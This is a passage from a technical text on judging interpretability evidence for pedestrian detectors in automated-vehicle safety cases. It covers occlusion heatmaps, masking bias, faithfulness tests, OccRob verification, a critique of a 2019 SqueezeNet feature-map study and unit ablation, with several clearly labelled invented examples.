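An invented heatmap shows how much the two metrics depend on the settings. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.90. The image has 20 cells, the pedestrian fills the middle column, and the patch covers one cell at a time. These are the scores with the patch in each cell:

| | Far left | Left | Middle | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
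| Head height | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chest height | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Thigh height | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Foot height | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The 0.55 comes from covering a piece of kerb beside the feet. The engineer repeats the test with a patch of 2 × 2 cells, which has 12 possible positions, six of them touching the pedestrian. If we assume for simplicity that the losses add up, covering the head and chest together lowers the score by 0.5 + 0.3, to 0.1.

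| Threshold $\rho$ | Precision, small patch | Coverage, small patch | Precision, large patch | Coverage, large patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | undefined (0/0) | 0/4 | 2/2 | 2/6 |
| 0.5 | 1/1 | 1/4 | 5/5 | 5/6 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 6/7 | 6/6 |

With the larger patch, coverage at a threshold of 0.5 rises from 25% to 83%, and precision at a threshold of 0.7 rises from 67% to 86%. The network is the same, and it still depends on the kerb exactly as much as before. Precision rises because a large patch over the kerb usually overlaps the feet as well, so the metric counts it as touching the body.

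A larger patch also raises the precision expected by chance. If hot positions were scattered at random, the expected precision would be 4/20 with the small patch and 6/12 with the large one. A reported precision of 50% would therefore be fairly good with the small patch but no better than chance with the large one. Readers can tell how it compares with chance only if the engineer also states the share of positions that touch the object.

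For a safety case, the most defensible $\rho$ is the detection threshold that the vehicle will use, because a hot position then means a missed pedestrian. The patch should scale with the person's size in the image, since a 29-pixel square hides the hand of a nearby person but all of a distant one. Pedestrians whose score is below $\rho$ without any patch need separate treatment. All their positions are hot, so their coverage is 100% and their precision equals the chance value, regardless of what the detector uses.

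Precision is undefined when no position is hot, as in the table's first row. If software prints zero in this case, a good result looks like the worst possible one. Leaving these images out of the average also distorts it, because it then describes only the more fragile detections. It is better to report how many images had no hot position.

The detector may use the kerb even if the heatmap is empty. If either the head or the kerb is enough for a detection, the score stays high when only one of them is covered, so covering one patch at a time misses the dependence. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) studied heatmap methods on data built from logical rules. Every method they analysed missed some of the necessary information in some scenarios.

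### When the patch itself is the problem

A heatmap looks the same whether the score fell because the legs were missing or because of the grey square's odd appearance.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed how large this effect can be. They blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in everyday photographs and tested ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on the results. The network soon changed its answers, even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first. Once they had blacked out a quarter of the image, most of the new answers had little to do with the photograph. At half, the answers shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the network was classifying the pattern of black squares.

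In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the car's score from 0.832 to 0.391. When they left the car visible and greyed out irregular pieces of the background, the score fell to 0.003. The larger drop does not by itself show that the background matters far more than the car.

The error can also have a direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but answers "healthy" once they mask irrelevant areas and leave the tumour in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network gives each answer on masked and on clean images:

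$$\text{bias}=\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of clean images that the network assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share for randomly masked images. If the network classifies half of the clean scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. If the shares stay the same, the bias is zero. The check takes little compute and needs no labels, so an engineer can run it before trusting any heatmap. A zero is only weakly reassuring because errors in opposite directions cancel.

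The objection probably applies less to a single sliding patch, because much of the evidence comes from images with many missing pieces. A 29 × 29 pixel patch hides only 1.7% of a 224 × 224 image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also notes that random removal can change the output more than orderly removal, since the scattered holes form a pattern of their own. But Jain and colleagues also show a photograph of a flatworm that ResNet-50 misclassifies wherever they mask it, so using a small patch does not rule out the problem.

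A plain fill can also fail by leaving information behind. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the holes in four ways. A classifier that recognised 92.3% of the original birds still got 26.4% right when the bird was only blurred and 13.3% when it was grey, presumably because the hole had the shape of a bird. A rectangular mask doesn't trace the outline, but a mask that follows the exact shape of a body part is likely to have the same problem.

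### Other fills and control patches

One reply to the objection is to repeat the test with several fill colours and trust only the positions that appear important under all of them. Jain and colleagues tried eight colours with LIME, a method that covers random combinations of regions and estimates from the scores how much each region matters. For ResNet-50, the regions that LIME ranked highest under one colour agreed with those under another hardly more than random choices would. A test using only black would not have revealed this. Agreement across colours would be better evidence, but it would not rule out effects of the square shape, which stays the same whatever the colour.

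Realistic infill uses a second network, called an inpainter, to fill the hole with content that fits the rest of the picture. In the bird experiment, this left only 8.9% of the birds recognisable. Random noise left even fewer recognisable (4.4%), but it produced images that look like nothing in the real world. Agarwal and Nguyen report that with infill, three heatmap methods were about as accurate as before or more accurate, and depended less on settings such as patch size.

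When Agarwal and Nguyen replaced part of a freight car with infill, the inpainter completed the car. In pedestrian detection, it may well draw new shins where a person's shins were masked, and the score will then stay high even if the detector relies on shins. The engineer would have to mask the whole leg or check by eye what the inpainter drew. The inpainter can also make mistakes, as it did when it added feathers and beaks to the background around a bird. Infilling 4,356 positions would take almost 15 minutes at the 0.2 seconds per image that Agarwal and Nguyen quote for somewhat larger images.

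Control patches take less work. The engineer places the same square on plain road, away from the pedestrian, and measures the drop. If the drop is 0.30 for the legs and 0.02 for empty road, the patch's strangeness explains little of the loss. If covering empty road instead produces a drop of 0.25, the heatmap provides almost no information about the legs.

*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) expresses a similar comparison as a ratio. It covers the highest-rated pixels inside the object, then those outside it, and divides the second relative loss in score by the first. If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.20 when the inside pixels are covered and to 0.72 when the outside pixels are, the relative losses are 0.75 and 0.10, and the ratio is about 0.13. A high ratio is an ambiguous warning, because the highest-rated pixels outside a pedestrian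 may be a kerb that the detector really uses. Covering plain road is a better control for strangeness alone.

Engineers can also change the network so that holes affect it less. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares missing, which made it change its answers much less often. With vision transformers, which divide an image into small tiles and process these as a set, engineers can leave out the missing tiles. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, this largely removed the bias without retraining. Later evidence is more mixed. In one of the image tests by Sridhar and colleagues, making a transformer ignore the masked tiles reduced the bias only from 0.170 to 0.150, while filling them with an average colour reduced it to 0.097.

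Their remedy leaves the network unchanged and adds a linear correction to its outputs, fitted so that the corrected answer for a masked image matches the original answer for the clean one. This reduced the bias to 0.009 in the same test. However, the correction moves the output towards the clean answer even when the mask hides the evidence for that answer. That may be acceptable for a brain scan with random holes, but in an occlusion test for pedestrians it could hide the loss of performance that the engineer wants to measure.

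*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) objects that retraining produces a different model from the one in use. This matters more in a safety case than in research, because a heatmap of the retrained network is not evidence about the network in the car. The obvious solution is to train the production network on images with parts covered from the start, and then test that network.

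Some researchers avoid leaving artificial holes in the image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which concerns networks that recognise AI-generated or altered pictures, replaces a region with the same region from a paired source image, so every pixel comes from a plausible picture. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created synthetic birds whose parts, such as a wing or a beak, can be removed before rendering the image. Developers of automated vehicles could do the same with a simulator, by rendering one street scene with and without a parked car in front of the pedestrian. This would avoid the grey square, but they would have to show that the simulated pedestrians are realistic enough.

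### Are the heatmaps faithful?

A heatmap is faithful if the regions it marks are the ones that influence the network's output. An unfaithful heatmap can still look sensible. Because people can easily accept a hot area on a pedestrian's body as proof that the detector works properly, the heatmap needs to be tested for faithfulness.

The usual test, called deletion or pixel flipping, covers regions in the order the heatmap ranks them and records how fast the score falls. A faithful heatmap should make it fall quickly. But covering regions makes the image unnatural, which accounts for some of the fall whatever the ranking, so the test has the same weakness as the heatmaps it is meant to check. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrated this by including a random ranking, which also lowered the score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues noted in *A Consistent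 and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that different versions of the test rank heatmap methods in conflicting orders. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) examined how the choice of fill contributes to this in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*.

The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that occlusion heatmaps generally score high on faithfulness metrics, although the metrics are inconsistent across models, data sets and even training stages. The high scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because an occlusion heatmap ranks regions by how much covering them lowers the model's score, and the deletion test rewards a ranking for lowering that score when those regions are covered. If the heatmap and the test use the same grey fill, they also share the same error.

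Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much the fill matters. They tested seven other heatmap methods on a transformer that classifies breast scans. They covered the scans in steps of 5% and summarised the network's confidence across all steps in one value, where a lower value means a more faithful heatmap. The table shows three of the methods and a random ranking.

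| Ranking | Black fill | White fill | Darkest value in the scan | Network ignores the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black fill, the best method beats a random ranking by 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. When the network ignores the covered regions instead, the best methods beat random by 0.176. The black value was far below anything in the scans, so almost any black region seems to have disrupted the network's predictions.

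Poolpol and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the fill. The same two methods lead in every column, and the differences between them are well within the margins of error, but the distance from random changes dramatically with the fill. The classifier was right in only 57% of cases, which is little evidence of how faithful the heatmaps are but leaves open whether the pattern holds for stronger networks.

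Heatmaps can also fail on a whole task. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* reports a negative result for its heatmaps and expressly limits it to AI-image detection. A good faithfulness score on breast scans or holiday photographs is therefore a poor reason to trust a heatmap of a pedestrian detector. The developer has to compare the heatmap with a random ranking on the detector itself, using the same fill as in the safety evidence.

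### What OccRob proves

A sliding-patch test checks only the positions where the patch is placed. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that, for one image and a rectangle of a given size, either proves that the network's answer stays the same wherever the rectangle lies or finds a position where the answer changes.

"Wherever" includes positions between pixels. Suppose a 2 × 2 image has the values 0.4 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.55 and 0.72 in the bottom row. A black one-pixel patch over the top right pixel changes 0.6 to 0. If the patch slides down by half a pixel, it covers half of each pixel on the right, and their values become 0.3 and 0.36. There are infinitely many such positions, so they cannot all be tested one by one.

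OccRob expresses the patch as a small neural network that takes the position and size of the rectangle and outputs the covered image. Guo and colleagues connect this network to the front of the one under test and run an existing verification tool on the combination. The tool searches for a rectangle position that changes the answer. Its search is complete, meaning that if it finishes without finding such a position, none exists. To save time, OccRob divides the possible positions into smaller areas and first tries the wrong answers to which the network already gives the highest scores.

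The rectangle can have one fixed colour, or each covered pixel can deviate from its original value by up to a limit $\varepsilon$. For a network with 600 neurons of the $\max(0,\cdot)$ type and 30 images of handwritten digits, the results with variable colours were:

| Rectangle | Limit $\varepsilon$ | Proved robust | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 pixels | 0.05 | 28 | 2 |
| 2 × 2 pixels | 0.40 | 24 | 6 |
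| 5 × 5 pixels | 0.05 | 25 | 5 |
| 5 × 5 pixels | 0.40 | 8 | 22 |

On traffic signs, a network with 343 such neurons passed for only 2 of 21 images in the hardest setting. A limit of 0.05 allows only a faint smudge. An opaque obstacle can change pixels by more than even 0.40, since a black coat in front of a white wall changes them by almost the full range. The fixed-colour rectangles are opaque but as plain as the grey square.

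The networks had between 70 and 1,300 of these neurons, all in fully connected layers, and they classified whole images instead of drawing boxes around objects. By comparison, a single feature map in a camera network contains 518,400 values at half the resolution of a high-definition frame. On a 32-core workstation, a proof for the 5 × 5 rectangle with the widest colour range took almost six minutes on average. Guo and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. They expect OccRob to improve along with the verification tools it relies on.

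For now, a developer might use this proof method on a small final classifier, such as one that reads a cropped traffic sign. The proof would cover the untested occlusion positions on the images analysed, but not a branch, a sticker of another shape, or a sign that is not among those images.

### Rectangles and parked cars

In test sets of naturally occluded pedestrians, a real car or tree hides the person instead of an unnatural patch, but it is hard to measure how much of the person is hidden. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (2022) criticises existing benchmarks because their definitions of occlusion differ widely and human annotators judge the level subjectively. The same detector can therefore look better or worse depending on the benchmark.

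A parked car that hides a pedestrian's legs covers about half of the body by height, but 36% of the skin by the rule of nines, which doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. The pedestrian therefore belongs in a test of "up to 40% hidden" by the second measure but not by the first, so the sub-claim about C% of the body is incomplete without a definition of the percentage. The method in the 2022 paper identifies which key points of the body are visible and uses them to estimate how much of the body's surface is visible in the image. It also handles people who are cut off by the edge of the image or partly hidden by other people or their own limbs.

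*The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) presents a benchmark with occlusion levels from 0 to 99% and uses it to compare seven popular detectors. The detectors missed more pedestrians as occlusion increased. CenterNet did best overall, followed by SSDlite, and RetinaNet did worst. For a safety case, a single detector's curve of recall against occlusion is more useful than the ranking, because it shows the level at which recall drops below the required value.

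The person's position matters as well as the level of occlusion. Somebody half hidden behind a parked van at the kerb may be about to step into the road. Feifel (2025) argues in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* that detection metrics should reflect such differences in risk.

It is hard to isolate the cause of a miss using natural photographs, however. People behind parked cars also tend to stand at the roadside, often in shadow, and any of these may contribute to a miss. An occlusion test changes only the covered area. The engineer can also cover each part of the body in turn, whereas a collection of street scenes may contain hundreds of hidden legs and hardly any hidden heads. If the engineer records activations along with the score, as in the 2019 pedestrian study, the test can also show which feature maps respond to the covered part.

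It therefore makes sense to use the heatmaps first, to decide which photographs to collect. If the head is hot in most of them, the developer needs pictures of people under umbrellas, behind signposts and beneath low branches. If the detector finds nearly all of these people, the grey square itself probably caused the losses, and the photographs become the evidence for the claim. If it misses many of them, the heatmaps have led the developer to a real fault that a test set full of parked cars would not have revealed.

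## Feature-map sensitivity: the 2019 pedestrian study

In most occlusion tests, the engineer covers part of a person and records the detection score. Burton and colleagues covered the lower half of pedestrians and recorded what happened to individual feature maps inside the network. They wanted to know whether an ordinary test set that includes some partly hidden people can reveal that a detector depends on one part of the body.

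### The network and the images

They used SqueezeNet, a small network that Iandola, Han and colleagues (2016) designed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image network, with a fiftieth of its weights. It consists mainly of eight "fire modules". In each module, a squeeze layer condenses the incoming feature maps into a smaller number. An expand layer then applies filters to these maps, half covering a single position and half covering 3 × 3 positions, and the module stacks the two resulting sets of maps. The fire6 module, for example, has 48 squeeze maps and 192 + 192 = 384 output maps.

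Burton and colleagues trained this network on CityPersons, 5,000 street photographs from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. Each pedestrian is labelled with two boxes, one around the whole body, including any hidden parts, and one around the visible part (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017, *CityPersons*). Fewer than 30% of the pedestrians are fully visible.

### How they decided that a map was active

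Burton and colleagues first displayed the activations as pictures and picked out feature maps that seemed to respond to the lower body. They then ran the network on 383 test images from Munich, masked the lower half of every pedestrian it had detected, and ran it again. A map counted as active if its average value in the lower half of the box was higher than its average over the whole image:

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p\in B}F_k(p)\;>\;\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{p\in T}F_k(p)$$

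$F_k$ is the feature map, $B$ the set of positions in the lower half of the box, and $T$ the set of all positions in the map. A map that averages 0.10 over the whole image is active if it averages 0.45 over a pedestrian's legs. It would also be active at 0.11, because any higher average over the legs is enough.

The table gives all ten published rows. "Maxpool5" is a layer that shrinks the maps by keeping only the highest value in each small window. The last column is the difference between the two shares, rounded to whole percentage points.

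| Layer | Channel | Active, lower half visible | Active, lower half masked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire5, 3 × 3 expand filters | 108 | 80.68% | 25.0% | 56 |
| Maxpool5 | 236 | 84.81% | 25.0% | 60 |
| Fire6, squeeze layer | 5 | 81.62% | 14.67% | 67 |
| Fire6, 3 × 3 expand filters | 72 | 84.63% | 5.0% | 80 |
| Fire6, joined output | 264 | 84.63% | 25.0% | 60 |
| Fire7, 3 × 3 expand filters | 74 | 80.29% | 19.67% | 61 |
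| Fire7, joined output | 266 | 80.29% | 17.67% | 63 |
| Fire8, joined output | 20 | 85.3% | 18.33% | 67 |
| Fire8, joined output | 165 | 80.52% | 21.67% | 59 |
| Fire9, squeeze layer | 49 | 80.95% | 20.5% | 60 |

Every map was active in more than 80% of cases when the lower half was visible and in at most 25% when it was masked. Burton and colleagues concluded that these maps are particularly sensitive to whether the lower body is visible. Since predictions alone would not have revealed this, they argued that engineers should reassess whether their test sets can uncover faults related to different body parts being occluded. They used the result as evidence against relying too heavily on such test sets. They also suggested extending the analysis to other feature maps and possibly retraining some layers or the whole network.

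In their submitted draft, Burton and colleagues also wrote that the analysis shows the network "is sensitive to particular body parts". The accepted version omits that sentence. Dropping it was sensible, because the experiment measured feature maps and not the network's decisions.

### Legs or any texture?

The maps may respond to legs, which is the obvious reading of the table, or to any detailed texture, because a plain mask removes all the detail in the area it covers. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 responds to vertical edges. It produces 200 − 40 = 160 at the edge of a trouser leg where neighbouring pixels have the values 40, 120 and 200, and zero on a plain surface of any colour. Masking the legs therefore removes its response there, even though the filter is not specific to legs.

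The activation rule makes a texture-sensitive map hard to distinguish from a real leg detector. Much of a street photograph is road and sky, where the map's values are low, so its average over the image is also low. Its values will be above that average on almost any person and below it on almost any plain mask.

Suppose one map responds only to legs and another to any texture. An invented set of results might look like this:

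| Area measured | Leg map active | Texture map active |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half of the person, visible | 80% | 80% |
| Lower half of the person, masked | 15% | 15% |
| Upper half of the person, visible | 20% | 80% |
| Hedge or shop window of the same size | 10% | 80% |

Burton and colleagues measured only what the first two rows describe, and the maps are identical in those rows. Measuring what the other two rows describe would have distinguished the maps without any additional masking.

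Control masks would also help. A leg map should stay active over the legs when the person's upper half is masked. If it does not, the map depends on more of the person than the legs, or the mask disrupts the network in general. Masking a patch of background, as in an ordinary occlusion test, checks for such disruption more directly. These controls matter because a value deep in the network depends on a much larger area of the image than its own position. That may also be why the maps were still active in 5% to 25% of the masked cases, as the edge of the mask or the person's upper body could have triggered them.

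The false detections could have served as another control. Burton and colleagues placed the masks on the network's own predictions, including the road sign it had mistaken for a pedestrian. If a supposed leg map was active on the lower half of the sign, it was responding to something other than legs. The study doesn't report such cases separately.

### Maps chosen for the result they show

The high values in the unmasked column are unsurprising, because Burton and colleagues selected maps that were active on the lower body. All ten values lie between 80.29% and 85.3%, which suggests a cut-off at 80%. The rows come from five modules, which have 2,304 feature maps in total in Iandola and colleagues' design. Searching that many maps would very likely find a few that are active in the lower half of most boxes, even in a network that recognises people mainly by their heads. The table therefore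 shows that such maps exist, but not how common they are or whether the network relies on them.

Using one set of images to choose the maps and another to test them would at least prevent chance from inflating the first column. Burton and colleagues do not say whether they did this.

They also don't say what the percentages are shares of. If the percentages were shares of the 383 images, each should correspond to a whole number of images, but only two of the twenty do. All ten masked values correspond to whole numbers out of 600 (14.67% is 88 out of 600, for example), while the unmasked values do not. The two columns may therefore describe different sets of boxes. Different samples are unlikely to explain a drop of 60 percentage points, but they would mean the study did not compare the same pedestrians before and after masking.

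### Ten rows, but perhaps seven maps

Judging by their channel numbers and the published design of SqueezeNet, some rows seem to list the same feature map twice. Burton and colleagues do not mention this.

In fire6, the joined output puts the 192 maps from the single-position filters before the 192 maps from the 3 × 3 filters. Channel 72 of the 3 × 3 filters should therefore reappear as channel 192 + 72 = 264 of the joined output, which the table lists. Fire7 has the same widths, so channel 74 of its 3 × 3 filters should reappear as channel 192 + 74 = 266, which is also in the table. Within each pair, the unmasked values agree to two decimal places (84.63% in fire6 and 80.29% in fire7).

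The masked values should then agree too, but they are 5.0% and 25.0% for the pair in fire6, and 19.67% and 17.67% for the pair in fire7. The software may have recorded the 3 × 3 maps before the network replaced negative values with zero, and the joined maps afterwards, but this would probably have changed the unmasked values as well. The masked results could also come from separate runs, or one of the numbers could be a misprint.

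A third pair, fire5 and maxpool5, is less certain. Fire5 has 128 filters of each kind, so its channel 108 should become channel 128 + 108 = 236, the number listed for maxpool5. The masked values agree but the unmasked ones differ, which is possible because pooling changes the averages. However, Iandola and colleagues' network has pooling layers after fire4 and fire8 but none after fire5, so Burton and colleagues must have used a variant they do not describe. The calculation for all three pairs assumes that this variant kept the original number of filters in each layer.

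If all three pairs are duplicates, the table describes seven maps instead of ten. The drop after masking is still large for every map, even with the less favourable value for fire6. But if the same map is listed at 5% in one row and 25% in another, differences of a few points between maps are not meaningful, and an assessor should ask for the raw activations before accepting the table as evidence.

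### Does a silent map mean a missed pedestrian?

A feature map that responds to legs should stop activating when the legs are no longer visible. The network may still detect the person by the head and shoulders, so the lost activation is a safety problem only if it pushes the detection score below the threshold.

Burton and colleagues did not report how many pedestrians the network missed after masking, so their experiment does not establish that the network depends too heavily on the lower body. They may have omitted this number partly because they used test images. Zhang and colleagues published the hand-drawn boxes only for the training and validation images, so other researchers cannot match detections in the test images with real pedestrians one by one.

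Masking only detected pedestrians also excludes everyone the network missed. If the network tends to miss people whose legs are hidden behind cars, the clearest examples of this fault are absent from the sample.

For a safety case, the result is therefore a good reason to test detection separately for each hidden body part. It is not evidence of whether the detector still detects pedestrians when their legs are hidden.

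### A better version of the experiment

A repeat could use the 500 validation images of CityPersons, which come from three cities and contain 3,938 people. The engineer could select the leg maps using one city and test them on the other two. The masks should be placed using the hand-drawn full-body boxes, so that the test includes pedestrians the network misses. For each person, the engineer would record how active the maps are and whether the network detects the person, first without a mask and then with a mask over the lower half, the upper half or nearby background.

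The most important addition would be a check of whether the network misses more people when the maps are inactive. Suppose the network detects 200 people before their legs are masked. After masking, a leg map becomes inactive for 150 of them, and the network misses 60 of those. The map stays active for the other 50, and the network misses 5. The miss rates are 40% and 10%, so the map's inactivity is associated with missed detections. If both rates were 40%, the map would be useless as a warning sign.

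Even a clear association can have another cause, such as the size of the person in the image. Gauerhof's thesis includes a 2020 study of a detector based on SqueezeNet, trained on a different collection of street scenes. The study reports the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over settings with different numbers of false alarms. For people between 100 and 200 pixels tall, the rate was 7.96% without occlusion and 25.72% with more than three quarters of the body hidden. For people between 50 and 75 pixels tall, it was 46.78% even without occlusion. A repeat should therefore compare silent and active maps among people of similar size. Switching off the map while the legs remain visible would then test whether detection depends on it.

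The engineer should also use more than one kind of mask, because the fill itself can cause failures. In another study in the thesis, from 2020, Gauerhof and her co-authors placed boxes at random positions in the test images. Grey boxes raised the miss rate from 29.03% to 35.49%, while boxes filled with noise raised it to 97.95%. The noise seems to have disrupted detection even outside the boxes.

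Real obstacles can provide a further check, because the visible-part boxes in CityPersons help to identify people whose legs are hidden. Zhang, Yang and Schiele (2018), in *Occluded Pedestrian Detection Through Guided Attention in CNNs*, found that people in the CityPersons training images were most often fully visible or had only the upper body, left side or right side in view. People with only the lower body in view were rarer. A test set with the same mix would contain many people with hidden legs but few with hidden heads, which supports Burton and colleagues' advice to re-examine test sets by body part.

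The same 2018 study comes closer than the 2019 experiment to connecting feature maps with missed pedestrians. Zhang, Yang and Schiele trained a larger detector on CityPersons and found maps that responded to heads, upper bodies and feet. They then compared its 512 top-level maps with the output of a separate network that locates 14 body points. For each image, more than 30% of the maps corresponded strongly to one of these points. This share is hard to interpret. The paper describes the measure as counting the positions where the two maps differ, which is presumably a mistake. If it counts agreement instead, two unrelated maps that are mostly empty would also score highly.

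An ordinary detector gives a feature map that responds to feet the same weight whether or not the feet are visible, so a person standing behind a car gets a lower score. The researchers added a small network that adjusts the weight of each map for each image, to give the visible parts more influence. This lowered the miss rate by 8 percentage points among pedestrians with between 20% and 65% of the body visible. The improvement suggests that how a network uses its body-part maps affects how many partly hidden people it finds, but it doesn't prove this, because the added network also gave the detector more capacity, and one version received information from the body-point network.

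The two studies in Gauerhof's thesis measured missed detections, but neither hid specific body parts or recorded feature maps. Gauerhof also describes work by Schwalbe, who found that a network's internal representation of body parts stayed largely the same for people of different sizes in the image. This stability would make it easier to follow a leg map from nearby to distant pedestrians, but it does not show how hiding the legs affects detection.

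## Unit ablation: ranking internal parts by what their loss costs

Unit ablation tests whether a detector needs a feature map by switching the map off and measuring how much performance drops. Repeating this for every map ranks them by the size of the drop. Masking part of the input, such as a pedestrian's legs, can also stop a feature map from responding, but without showing whether the detector needed that map.

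Safety engineers can use such a ranking to support claims about what the network has learned, for example that it doesn't depend on a single unit to detect legs. They can also use it to decide which parts of the computation to protect against hardware faults. The ranking is much stronger evidence for decisions about hardware, because a hardware fault can actually make a unit fail.

### Three ways to remove a unit

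The cost of losing unit $u$ is

$$L_u = m(f)-m(f_{u\to r})$$

where $m(f)$ is the intact network's result on a chosen set of images, such as its recall, and $f_{u\to r}$ is the same network with the output of $u$ fixed at a replacement value $r$.

The simplest replacement for a unit's output is zero. Another is the unit's mean output over many images. A third is a resampled value, which is the unit's output for another, randomly chosen image. For a feature map, the engineer can copy the whole map from the other image. The engineer should repeat the test with several such images, because one may show a crowd and another an empty road.

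The choice of replacement value can greatly change a ranking. For example, a unit that outputs 5.0 for every image carries no information about the scene, but later layers have adapted to its constant contribution. Setting it to zero may severely degrade the network's performance, while replacing it with its mean or a resampled value changes nothing. The unit could therefore rank first under zero ablation and last under the other two methods.

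When a map is mostly empty, setting it to its mean can be more disruptive than setting it to zero. If the map is 1 at 10% of positions and 0 elsewhere, setting it to zero changes only that 10%, while setting it to its mean of 0.1 changes every position and spreads faint evidence of legs across the road and the sky. This may be why Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing units at their mean damaged their networks more than fixing them at zero. They used zero for all their ablations.

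A software mistake can also leave the unit switched on. Many networks apply batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean from each map, divides by a stored spread, and usually then rescales and shifts the result. Setting a filter's weights to zero makes the convolution output zero, but if the stored mean is −2 and the spread is 1, the normalised map has the value 2 everywhere before any rescaling or shift. Overriding the activation after normalisation avoids this.

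### Overall accuracy and single classes

The ranking depends on the metric and the images at least as much as on the replacement value. In this invented example, a test set contains 9,000 cars and 1,000 pedestrians, and a separate set contains 200 pedestrians whose legs are hidden. An engineer sets three feature maps to zero, one at a time.

| Feature map | Extra cars missed | Extra pedestrians missed | Drop in overall recall | Drop in pedestrian recall | Drop in recall, legs hidden |
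|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wheels) | 300 | 10 | 3.1 points | 1.0 point | 0.5 points |
| B (legs) | 30 | 120 | 1.5 points | 12.0 points | 2.0 points |
| C (rounded outlines) | 200 | 40 | 2.4 points | 4.0 points | 15.0 points |

The units rank A, C, B by their effect on overall recall and B, C, A by their effect on pedestrian recall. C ranks first for pedestrians whose legs are hidden, because the detector has to find them by their heads.

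A dispute among researchers in 2018 turned on this kind of difference. Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class it responds to most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.8 for pedestrians and 0.2 for everything else scores 0.6. They then removed units from three image classifiers and compared each unit's selectivity with the damage, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. In a small network for handwritten digits the correlation was 0.095. In an 11-layer network for small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective maps tended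 to matter less.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy did not show the damage from removing a unit. They removed units from networks trained on two large photograph collections, ImageNet (1,000 object classes) and Places (365 scene classes). One unit in the Places network responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms.

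The test set has 200 images per class, so the network classified 46 fewer hostel images and 30 fewer bedroom images correctly, a total of 76. A 0.2-point drop in accuracy over all 73,000 images is about 146 images, so these two of the 365 classes account for roughly half of the net loss.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the largest drop in any single class well. Removing a single unit from the last convolutional layer of the Places network lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points for over half of the units.

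However, the largest of many drops is partly due to chance. Suppose that removing a unit made a random 3% of answers wrong and another random 3% right, harming no class in particular. On Places, with 365 classes and 200 images per class, the worst-hit class would still typically lose about 5 points. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 test images per class, it would lose about 11. A 10-point drop is therefore fairly convincing on Places but not on ImageNet. The bed unit's result is convincing because the drop easily exceeds what chance would produce and because the damaged classes are ones where beds matter. An engineer can avoid the problem by naming the class of interest, such as pedestrians at night, before running the test.

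### Two copies of one unit

Suppose a detector's score is the maximum of two identical units, $\max(a,b)$ with $a=b$. Removing either unit alone leaves the score unchanged, because the other still supplies the same value, but removing both eliminates the score. A ranking based on single ablations therefore places the two most important units in the network last.

Networks do contain redundancy of this kind. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network that classified 94.64% of handwritten digits correctly, then removed the 20 units of its first hidden layer one at a time. Here are five of those units.

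| Unit | Drop in overall accuracy | Effect on single digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 points | accuracy on 5 rises by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 points | mainly 1, 6 and 9 suffer |
| 19 | 11.6 points | mainly 1 suffers |
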